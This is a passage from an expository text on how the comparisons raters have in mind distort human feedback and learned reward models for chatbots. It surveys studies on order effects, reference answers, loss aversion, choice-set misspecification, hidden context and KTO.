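Both models are now several generations old, and how an AI picks candidates is little evidence of how people rate answers. We might also expect weaker effects for text. The hiring study found the predicted attraction effect when it described candidates' qualifications with numbers, which make it obvious that one candidate is worse on every count. Two long answers about a deposit seldom differ so clearly, and a rater may not notice that one is strictly worse than the other. The similarity effect doesn't depend on noticing this, and may be the most likely of the three when several answers come from one model.

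### Candidates that are too alike

Answers from one model can be so alike that we learn very little from a rater's choice between them. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, propose a way to detect this before people start rating. For each prompt, they sample several answers from each of two models and measure how easily the two sets can be told apart, which they call separability. Both people and AI judges gave more consistent preferences when separability was high.

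Developers who want a preference from every pair may make the problem worse. For HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators could reject both answers but couldn't call them equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely at small differences. If two answers differ only in a heading, annotators may then choose based on the heading. Before training, Wang and colleagues removed the 22% of samples in which annotators' preferences cancelled out.

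Answers can also differ in wording yet all lack what a rater wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the chatbot produces only secular replies, people who want a faith-based one can't show that preference, however many replies they compare.

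To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which expressed different values. The values varied along two dimensions that researchers use to compare cultures: traditional or secular, and survival or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

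Raters usually see at most four answers to a prompt. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average and a survival-focused one 30% of the time. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help, because different words often expressed the same values. Asking a model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values did help. The set then included a traditional answer 60% of the time and a survival-focused one 53% of the time.

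Zhang and colleagues also trained models to follow particular values, using several standard methods. The methods largely failed to learn traditional or survival values from answers sampled in the usual way, even when those answers came from 21 different models. The same methods did much better with deliberately varied answers from one model. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

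The coverage figures are approximate because an AI judge sorted the models' answers by the values they expressed, and it was right 80 to 91% of the time on answers with known labels. A varied set of answers also helps only in the ways that someone thought to vary it. For example, the tenant's four answers could express different outlooks on life and still all omit the law on double compensation.

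A wider range of answers also changes the comparison for raters who give scores. A rater might score a plain secular answer highly when the other three are similar, but lower when another answer directly addresses the rater's faith. Developers who diversify the answers therefore learn more about what people prefer, but they can't assume that scores from the new sets are comparable with scores from the old ones.

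### What the rater saw earlier

Raters who see one answer at a time still see the answers in a sequence, and position in a sequence can affect judgments. *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) describes experiments in which 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of six oral exams. Good performances never got an A when they came first, but the same performances got one 11.5% of the time when they came fifth. Poor performances got an F 22.4% of the time when they came first and 30.6% of the time when they came fifth.

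Unkelbach and Memmert explain this as calibration. Judges have to work out how performances map onto the available grades, but at the start they don't know how good or bad later performances will be. If a judge gives the first student an A, no higher grade is left for a better one, and giving a far better performance the same A would be inconsistent. Judges therefore avoid extreme grades until they have a feel for the range of performances.

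Decision by sampling, the theory that people judge a case by its rank among remembered cases, can predict the same pattern without assuming that judges want to be consistent. A judge compares the first performance with all those in long-term memory, including the best and worst they have ever seen. They compare later performances mostly with the current group, which has a narrower range, so a good performance more easily ranks at the top.

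An experiment with gymnastics judges favours calibration. All of them rated one performance as bad, average or good, but half of them expected to rate seven more afterwards. Of the judges who expected no more, 57.2% gave an extreme rating, compared with 25% of those who expected seven more. Neither group had seen any other performances, so the difference must have come from what they expected to see next. Memories of earlier gymnasts could still contribute to order effects in longer series.

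If raters calibrate in the same way, an excellent chatbot answer might get a 5 at the start of a session but a 7 later. Showing the answers in random order would stop this from favouring any one model, but early scores would still differ too little between good and bad answers. Unkelbach and Memmert expect larger effects when the criteria are vague, the series is long and the judgments have consequences. The effect could therefore appear when raters judge the overall quality of legal advice, but should not when they check whether a sum is correct. Expertise doesn't guarantee protection, because experts may be more anxious to stay consistent.

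One remedy is to have judges give all their scores at the end, though they may form impressions along the way and then adjust them too little. Another is to have them treat each case as separate. Football referees gave yellow cards for 36.4% of ten fouls when they judged them in the order of a match, and for 47.3% when they judged them in random order. Experts had chosen fouls that deserved a card about half the time. A practice round might help raters by showing them the range of answers before their scores count, if they treat the practice and the real work as one series.

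Calibration depends on an answer's position, but the quality of the previous answer may matter too. In Bordalo and colleagues' memory model, a small gap between an answer and the norm pulls the judgment towards the norm (assimilation), and a striking gap pushes it away (contrast). Suppose the tenant's answer, worth 6, comes after a slightly better one that sets the norm at 7. If the model's weight σ is 0.2, the valuation rises to 7 + 0.2 × (6 − 7) = 6.8. If the previous answer was outstanding and set the norm at 9, σ might be 1.5, and the valuation falls to 9 + 1.5 × (6 − 9) = 4.5. (The values of σ are again invented.)

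Evidence from chatbot ratings is less clear. Chatbot Arena voters did not become harsher in the comparison after they saw stronger models, which counts against a strong contrast effect between votes. But those voters judged pairs of answers and could ask something completely different each time. A paid rater who scores ten answers to the same prompt can much more easily compare each answer with the previous one.

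Order can also matter within a pair. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. The response they read last may have made a stronger impression, but Wang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which different annotators judged each pair in each order. Their preferences were often inconsistent, especially for difficult questions, but this could reflect disagreement between people as well as an effect of order.

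Inconsistencies like these don't necessarily average out across raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback was systematic and leaned in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the context. Earlier answers are one such cue, but these figures don't separate their effect from that of other cues.

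### Reference answers shown on purpose

Developers can also choose what raters compare a response with by showing them a reference answer. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *RADE* for casual conversation, where many different replies can be good. Older automatic methods scored a chatbot's reply by its similarity to a single reply from the original conversation. If the original speaker had said that they shop online, a reply that Amazon is good but expensive would score badly, even though both replies are sensible.

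The 40 annotators in this project saw the original reply with a score already attached. They rated the chatbot's reply on the same five-point scale, using the original as a benchmark rather than the only right answer, so the chatbot's reply could score higher. They could also revise the original's score if it seemed wrong. They rated qualities such as relevance and fluency separately, and the researchers combined these ratings into an overall score.

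Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.533 and 0.554 on three sets of conversations, about 10,000 in all. To find out whether the references improved agreement, researchers would have to compare it with the agreement between people who rated the same replies without references.

When raters see a reference answer with its score, the text gives them something to compare the response with, and the score may act as an anchor. If showing a reference scored 4 leads people to give more 4s, developers might mistake that for better agreement. Researchers could separate the effects of the text and the score by showing the same reference with a 3 to some raters and a 5 to others.

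Studies of AI judges provide more direct evidence, because researchers can easily run the same judge with and without a reference. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had financial analysts mark 1,200 AI answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and business as correct or incorrect. They then asked AI judges to do the same. The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa:

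| Reference given to GPT-4o | All questions | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Correct answer written by a person | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

A correct reference helped most where the judge didn't know the answer. With one, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller judge than GPT-4o, reached 0.63 agreement with the analysts, well above GPT-4o without a reference. The analysts saw the same human-written answers, which may explain part of the agreement. But the questions had definite answers, which limits how far a shared reference could mislead both sides. Today's judges can answer many more questions unaided, so a reference would presumably help them less on questions like these.

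Wrong references lowered the judges' agreement with the analysts. Krumdick and colleagues edited correct answers so that they kept their style but reached a false conclusion. With these as references, agreement on questions that GPT-4o could answer fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. An irrelevant reference from another question did not lower agreement (0.50). The judges mostly marked correct answers as wrong because they didn't match the reference, though a judge occasionally detected the error and disregarded the reference. References can also be wrong by accident. In part of MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, 15 of the 40 reference answers that Krumdick and colleagues checked were incorrect or inconsistent.

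People might resist a wrong reference better than these judges did, especially if they know the subject, but a layperson probably couldn't. If a developer showed the tenant's raters a lawyer's answer with an outdated deadline, the raters would have good reason to trust it and to mark down every chatbot that gave the correct deadline.

References also help when a question has no single correct answer, but the judge needs instructions for using them. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 AI judges on five sets of answers that people had compared. With the researchers' own instructions but no reference, the judges picked the same answer as people 73.7% of the time. Two existing methods that added a reference with little guidance reached 74.0% and 74.8%. When the instructions explained how to use the reference to check facts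 and judge quality, agreement with people rose to 79.1%. The judges also agreed with one another more often (81.4% instead of 76.6%).

Those instructions also told judges to discourage content that went beyond the reference. This may reduce padding, but it can also stop judges from rewarding an answer that is better than the reference. If the reference for the tenant's question omits the law on double compensation, a judge following the instructions could penalise the one answer that mentions it.

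## What a hidden comparison does to the learned reward

Developers usually train a reward model on raters' judgments without knowing what the raters compared each response with, though developers who show raters a reference answer know at least part of it. Whether not knowing does any harm depends on the form of the feedback and on how raters use the comparison.

### When the comparison cancels out

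As earlier examples showed, a reference that a rater applies equally to two answers cancels out of the choice between them. Answers worth 6 and 5 differ by one point whether the rater has an ideal answer or a typical chatbot's in mind, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the better one a 73% chance of winning either way. In general, if b(x) is the quality of the alternative the rater has in mind for prompt x,

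σ([r(x, A) − b(x)] − [r(x, B) − b(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way to train language models on pairwise choices without a separate reward model, proves that adding an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward doesn't change the predicted probability of a ranking of any length. The addition multiplies every term in the formula by exp(f(x)), which then cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, concludes that developers shouldn't read a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality, but should test whether the model predicts new choices and what happens when they train a language model with it.

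Such an amount also leaves the final chatbot unchanged, at least in theory. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ),

where π_start is the starting model and τ is the strength of the penalty. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies this by the same factor for every answer to the prompt. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so they don't change. If raters hold all answers to legal questions to a very high standard, that alone doesn't make the chatbot worse at legal questions.

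Raw scores do seem to mean different things for different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) examined a reward model trained on human judgments of how helpful a chatbot was. For each of ten prompts, the researchers used the model to score 100 answers and compared each answer's score with its rank among the 100. The relationship varied by prompt, so a given score could be near the top for one prompt and in the middle for another. If differences in what raters had in mind cancelled out of every choice, they can't explain this variation. It may just reflect how much the answers to each prompt differ.

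The hidden comparison no longer cancels out when raters choose between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such choices because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the better one is easier to identify. But in this argument, an answer's score doesn't depend on what the rater compares it with. Suppose a rater compares a legal answer worth 7 with an ideal answer worth 9, and a greeting reply worth 5 with a typical reply worth 4. The legal answer then scores −2 and the greeting reply scores 1, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the greeting reply a 95% chance of winning.

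### When it stays in the score

A pointwise rating covers only one answer, so the effect of the rater's hidden comparison doesn't cancel out, and the better of two answers can get the lower score. Under the simple scoring rule, an answer worth 7 gets a 2 when the rater compares it with an ideal answer worth 9, while an answer worth 5 gets a 5 when the rater compares it with a typical chatbot's answer. How much this matters depends on why raters' comparisons differ.

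The alternatives that raters have in mind may differ because the answers respond to different prompts. If everyone who rates answers to one prompt has the same alternative in mind, that alternative acts like f(x) and does not change the best policy. It can still mislead developers who use the scores in other ways. Developers who keep only answers rated 4 or higher as training examples would discard the better answer and keep the worse one. Those who use average scores to find a chatbot's weakest topics might instead find the topics with the strictest raters.

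Raters of the same prompt may also compare answers with different things. If developers assign raters to answers at random, these differences average out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a model fitted to scores by least squares learns each answer's average score across everything the data leaves out. Under the simple rule, that average is 4 plus the answer's quality minus the average quality of the alternatives. The same amount is subtracted for every answer, so the order is still right, though developers need more ratings to find it.

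More ratings don't help when the comparison depends on the answer. A developer might send long, technical answers to lawyers and short ones to laypeople. If the lawyers compare answers with a colleague's work and the laypeople compare them with other chatbots, the reward model learns to penalise length and technical detail. The answer can also prompt a particular comparison, as in the earlier example of raters comparing a polite refusal with other refusals.

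### How a comparison can reverse a choice

The cancellation argument assumes that raters subtract the alternative's quality as a single number. They may instead compare an answer with the alternative on each attribute separately and show loss aversion, caring more about shortfalls than about equally large advantages. In experiments by Tversky and Kahneman, the typical person gave losses of money 2.25 times as much weight as gains, according to *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

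Suppose raters count shortfalls double. Answer A scores 6 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, while answer B scores 4 for accuracy and 7 for warmth. Some raters compare them with an expert's answer, which is accurate but cool (7 and 3), and others with a typical chatbot's, which is warm but less accurate (4 and 7):

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Compared with the expert's answer | Compared with the typical chatbot's |
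|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| B | 4 | 7 | −6 + 4 = −2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Raters prefer answer A when they judge by the expert's standard and answer B when they judge by the chatbot's. They agree about how accurate and warm both answers are, and they all give shortfalls the same weight. If they weighed shortfalls and advantages equally, B would lead by one point in both cases. The preference reverses whenever shortfalls count more than 1.5 times as much as advantages.

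If raters judge only overall quality, loss aversion can't reverse a choice, because the better answer scores higher against any alternative. But it can change how strong the preference looks. Suppose two answers are worth 7 and 5. Compared with an alternative worth 4, they are 3 and 1 points better, which gives the better answer an 88% chance of being chosen. Compared with an alternative worth 9, they fall short by 2 and 4 points, which loss aversion doubles to 4 and 8, and the chance rises to 98%. A reward model trained on choices from raters who had the second alternative in mind would learn twice as large a difference in quality.

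Nobody has measured whether people who rate chatbots are loss-averse in this way. Ethayarajh and colleagues think people almost certainly judge text differently from money. The example therefore shows that a hidden comparison can reverse a pairwise choice, but not how often it does.

A choice can also reverse when raters compare unfinished answers. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) consider raters who compare partial chains of reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Suppose one chatbot has started a correct but lengthy calculation of what the landlord owes, and another has already given a rough figure. Raters who expect the calculation to be completed correctly should prefer the first, while those who expect a mistake may prefer the second. The two chains have also reached different points, so an amount that depends on the starting point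 no longer cancels neatly.

Kim and colleagues therefore score each step by its regret, which is the value of the best possible continuation minus the value of taking this step and then continuing as the model that wrote it would. This resembles the regret formula that Knox and colleagues tested with a delivery game, but it allows for a model that continues imperfectly. Training with this score improved results on mathematical benchmarks and datasets of human preferences. These results support the training method but are only weak evidence about raters, because Kim and colleagues rely on earlier psychology, including Kahneman and Miller's, for the claim that people judge reasoning by imagined alternatives.

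### Feedback as a choice from hidden options

If developers knew what raters had in mind, they could interpret the feedback accordingly. Jeon and colleagues explain how in their theory of feedback as a choice, which they call reward-rational implicit choice. The probability that a person chooses option c from a set of options C is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(k))),

where the sum runs over every option k in the set. The grounding function ψ translates each option into behaviour, because a reward function can score what a robot does but not the press of a button. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, with 0 meaning a random choice.

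For example, someone with a robot's off switch chooses between the robot stopping where it is and carrying on. If the person presses the switch, the robot can infer that stopping is probably better than what it was about to do. Likewise, a person who gives a thumbs-up chooses the chatbot's answer, and one who gives a thumbs-down chooses the reference alternative.

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to a short, accurate answer. The developer wants to know whether this user cares about brevity or accuracy, and considers both equally likely beforehand. An answer is worth 1 if it has the quality the user cares about and 0 if it doesn't, and β is 2. If the user compared the answer with an imagined long, accurate one, someone who cares about brevity would give a thumbs-up with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.88. Someone who cares about accuracy would see no difference between the answers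 and give a thumbs-up with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user cares about brevity rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5) = 0.64.

| Imagined alternative | Chance of a thumbs-up if the user wants brevity | Chance if the user wants accuracy | Probability afterwards that the user wants brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate | 88% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Short and wrong | 50% | 88% | 0.36 |
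| Long and wrong | 88% | 88% | 0.50 |

The same thumbs-up is evidence for brevity, for accuracy or for neither, depending on an answer that nobody wrote down.

If the developer wrongly guesses what the user compared an answer with, more feedback makes the resulting error worse. Jeon and colleagues combine pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the user gives five such thumbs-ups, each time comparing the answer with an imagined one that is short and wrong, but the developer assumes it was long and accurate. The developer becomes 94% sure that the user wants brevity, when the correct figure is 6%.

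Users also choose which kind of feedback to give, and Jeon and colleagues suggest learning from that choice too. Someone who writes a correction could have pressed the thumbs-down button instead, and most people could have given no feedback. But to use this information, a developer has to guess even more about which options the user considered.

### Guessing the options wrongly

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its opening example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

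Freedman and colleagues sorted such mistakes into five classes, each named with a letter and a number. The number shows how the set of options the robot assumes the person had relates to the real set. The letter shows whether the person could choose the best option across both sets (A) or only the robot thinks they could (B).

They tested the classes in four simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a goal and varying amounts of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set of options. The robot inferred from it how much the person cared about lava and about travel time, then planned a route of its own. Regret here means how much true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one, so a negative value means that the mistake helped:

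| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves out some real options and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves out some real options and adds others | 2.059 |

There is no B1 because, when the robot's set is too small, it can't include an option the person lacks. The median regret was zero in every class, so the robot often lost nothing. A few very large regrets account for the high average in B3, where the largest was 24.7.

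The figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images. Freedman and colleagues proved more generally that expected regret is exactly zero when two conditions hold. The person must give the same feedback whichever of the two sets they have, and any pair of sets must be just as likely to occur with the person's and the robot's sets swapped. Each harmful mistake then has an equally likely mirror image that helps by the same amount.

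Chatbot developers can't count on this symmetry. Their mistakes probably lean in one direction, for instance if they regularly assume that users compare answers with better alternatives than users actually do. Users might also give different feedback if they had the other set of alternatives in mind. The same person may give a mediocre answer a thumbs-up when comparing it with a refusal and a thumbs-down when comparing it with a lawyer's answer.

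In class B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set, and the robot then learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose a user who likes short answers gives a thumbs-up to a long one because they imagined an even longer one. If the developer assumes the user had a short answer in mind, and at first thinks the user is equally likely to prefer short or long answers, the developer becomes 88% sure that the user prefers long ones (again with a β of 2).

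The mistakes in these experiments were random, except in one example with a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an end point. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided all the lava but didn't reach the goal. The person had to demonstrate a long route through some lava, and the robot inferred that they had rejected the safer one. This wrong assumption about one route led to a regret of 0.666.

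Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. In the brevity example, a developer could assume that the user had both the long, accurate answer and the short, wrong one in mind. The chance of a thumbs-up is then 47% whether the user wants brevity or accuracy, so the probability that the user wants brevity stays at 0.5. The developer learns nothing from this thumbs-up but isn't misled by it.

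All of this evidence comes from simulated people who gave demonstrations rather than ratings in small grids. It shows which kinds of mistake can be dangerous in principle, but the size of the regret doesn't carry over to chatbots, and nobody knows which kinds are common in chatbot ratings.

### Raters who have different comparisons in mind

The examples so far mostly concern one rater, but a reward model learns from many. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their examples include who the rater is, which instructions they followed and passing errors of judgment. They don't discuss reference alternatives, but the alternative a rater compares an answer with also fits the definition.

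They proved that when raters compare every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count, a rule also used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer:

Borda count of A = average of P(A beats B) over all other answers B.

Training a reward model on people's choices can give a different winner from averaging their scores. Suppose 60% of raters compare answers A and B from the table on accuracy and warmth with an expert's answer, and 40% compare them with a typical chatbot's. If all raters choose the answer with the higher total, A wins 60% of the choices, and the reward model ranks it first. But the average total is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−4) = −2.2 for A and 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 0 = −1.2 for B. A model trained on the same raters' scores would rank B first, because the minority prefers B by 4 points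 and the majority prefers A by only 1.

Which result is better depends on why some people react strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, but the poorer students badly need the information. Averaging gives proper weight to their need. If a strong reaction comes only from comparing an answer with a warmer chatbot, there is less reason to let it outweigh the majority.

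The ranking can also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose raters also see answer C, which is as warm as B but slightly less accurate (3 for accuracy and 7 for warmth). Its total is −4 compared with the expert's answer and −2 compared with the chatbot's. Raters who think of an expert rank the answers A, B, C, and the others rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model now ranks B above A, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. This differs from the decoy effects that Zhang and colleagues model in *DeepHalo*, because adding C doesn't change any rater's preference between A and B.

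*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that if no single set of scores fits everyone's choices, training finds the scores that come closest, and pairs that appear more often count for more. In the example, A would rank first if nearly all the choices were between A and B. A developer who changes which answers raters see can therefore change the learned reward even if every rater judges as before.

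Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the reward model ranks answers by their average scores if the hidden variation is independent for each answer and has the same distribution. The warmth example doesn't meet the independence condition, because switching from the expert's answer to the chatbot's lowers A's total and raises B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from only which answer won.

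### Hidden context in chatbot data

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of it, raters chose the more helpful of two answers, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models without telling them which instruction the raters had followed. They then presented answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

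| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a different kind of reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. The column shows how much of the variation in scores the model can attribute to the answers. The rest comes from hidden context, and was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of judgment. This is good evidence that hidden differences in what raters are asked to do can distort a real reward model. It is weaker evidence about hidden comparisons, which may differ from each other less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

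A range of scores also lets developers be cautious by ranking answers by the very bottom of the predicted range. When the researchers did this, one model preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time instead of 32.1%, and it judged helpfulness just as accurately. In the warmth example, this method would favour B, whose worst total is −2, over A, whose worst is −4. It makes sense when some raters see a danger that others overlook, but if raters only have different standards, it judges each answer by the standard that answer meets least well.

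Developers may not be able to detect hidden groups of raters from the raters' choices alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that two equally large groups with opposite preferences produce the same pairwise data as raters with no preference. If half the raters compare A and B with an expert's answer and choose A, while the other half compare them with a chatbot's answer and choose B, the even split looks like indifference.

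Rankings of three or more answers can reveal more than pairwise choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of rater and that longer rankings are necessary. In the example with answer C, indifferent raters would produce all six orders about equally often, while the two groups would produce only the orders A-B-C and B-C-A. A developer could then see that there were two groups, but not whether they differed in what they compared the answers with or in how much they valued warmth.

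Forcing raters to choose can also hide the lack of a clear preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when researchers can distinguish lasting differences between raters from choices made without a clear preference because the form required one. A rater who finds both answers far worse than an expert's may not care which wins, but their choice looks the same in the data as a real preference.

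The reason raters disagree matters because it determines the remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A developer might train a chatbot to adapt to each person if raters value different things, but should improve the question if they only understand it differently. The same applies to comparisons. If a chatbot learned to give one user less warm answers because that user happened to think of a lawyer while rating, it would have adapted to an artifact of the rating form rather than to the user's values.

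### Training with an explicit reference point

Some training methods include a reference point in the formula. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), by Ethayarajh and colleagues. It trains a chatbot directly on answers that people have marked as good or bad, and it draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

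KTO gives each answer an implied reward, which measures how much more likely the chatbot has become to give that answer since training began:

r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)).

Leaving aside scaling constants, the value of a good answer is then σ(r − z₀), and the value of a bad one is σ(z₀ − r), where z₀ is the reference point. Training pushes good answers above the reference point and bad ones below it, which increases both values. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against all the answers the chatbot could give, so they define z₀ as the average implied reward of the chatbot's own answers.

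The chatbot learns most from answers close to the reference point, because the curve σ is steepest at zero. An answer 4 points above the reference point has about 7% as much influence as one exactly at it. This can protect the chatbot from mislabelled examples, which often lie far on the wrong side of the reference point, but it can also make the chatbot ignore difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

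Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow because the chatbot would have to write many new answers during training. KTO instead estimates it from a small batch of examples. It pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that this estimate is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people would give too much weight to answers they had recently rated, even for unrelated prompts. They consider this plausible given how memory works, but did not test it on raters.

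*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a later method, BCO, that instead averages the implied rewards of good and bad answers in the batch, which makes training more stable. Neither method uses information about what people had in mind when they pressed the buttons.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved a counterpart to the cancellation argument. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same pairwise choices, but they imply different values for the same answers if the reference point stays fixed. Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, and the reference point is 3. Their values are 0.27 and 0.12, so both are disappointing. If we add 3 to both rewards, the values become 0.88 and 0.73, and both are good. Pairwise choices can't distinguish these two situations, although the difference matters to the person reading the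 answers.

In an experiment with a small language model, removing the reference point lowered its score on mathematical word problems from 53.5 to 49.5, and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 49.0. Scores for general knowledge and programming hardly changed. This shows that a reference point can help training, but not that it matches the one people use. The feedback came from an AI's preferences between pairs of answers, and the researchers labelled each winner good and each loser bad. People who give a thumbs-up have usually seen only one answer.

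The mathematics behind KTO is more flexible than KTO itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a whole family of training methods in which an answer's value depends on

r(x, y) − (average of r over a reference distribution Q).

In KTO, Q, the set of answers that a response is compared with, contains the chatbot's own answers. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* shows that Direct Preference Optimization belongs to the same family of training losses, with the rejected answer as the only member of Q. A developer who knew that raters compared a chatbot's answers with those of housing lawyers could, in principle, put lawyers' answers in Q instead.

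Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, considered what people believe a chatbot can produce, rather than what it does produce. According to prospect theory, people give too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. Someone with a 20% chance of winning $100 and a 60% chance of winning $50 might treat the chances as 30% and 50%. A user might likewise give too much weight to a chatbot's rare brilliant or terrible answers when deciding what to expect from it.

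Liu and colleagues built this distortion into several training methods. They also updated the baseline model every few steps, so the baseline rises as the chatbot improves, much as a user's standard rises as they get used to better answers. A chatbot trained on answers collected in advance usually ends up worse than one trained on its own fresh answers. For one model, training on fresh answers made the win rate for following instructions 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. The new methods closed this gap without fresh answers, provided the old ones were good enough.

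These gains don't show how people perceive chatbots. Liu and colleagues assumed that the distortion has the same shape as in experiments with money, because it isn't feasible to measure it over the vast number of answers a chatbot could give. The baseline update may also help for purely technical reasons. Evidence is still missing on which reference points people use when they judge language and how these vary between people and subjects, a gap that Ethayarajh and colleagues had already listed as an open problem.

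## Finding out which comparison raters use, and choosing one

Researchers can ask raters what they compare a chatbot's answer with, or infer it from the scores they give. Neither method is conclusive, but each can catch some of what the other misses.

### Asking raters

In a think-aloud study, people describe their thoughts while they work, so a rater might remark that a lawyer would have mentioned the deadline. In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks people how they understood a question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest such interviews for finding out whether raters interpret a criterion differently, because repeated ratings can't reveal this. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give consistent scores, and so can someone who always compares answers with a lawyer's.

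The main weakness of asking is that people can give convincing reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Some explanations still matched the original choice, so people may have remembered their real reasons even when they didn't report a swap.

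These participants explained their choices afterward. Thinking aloud during the task leaves people less time to invent a reason, but being asked to do so might lead them to imagine a lawyer they wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

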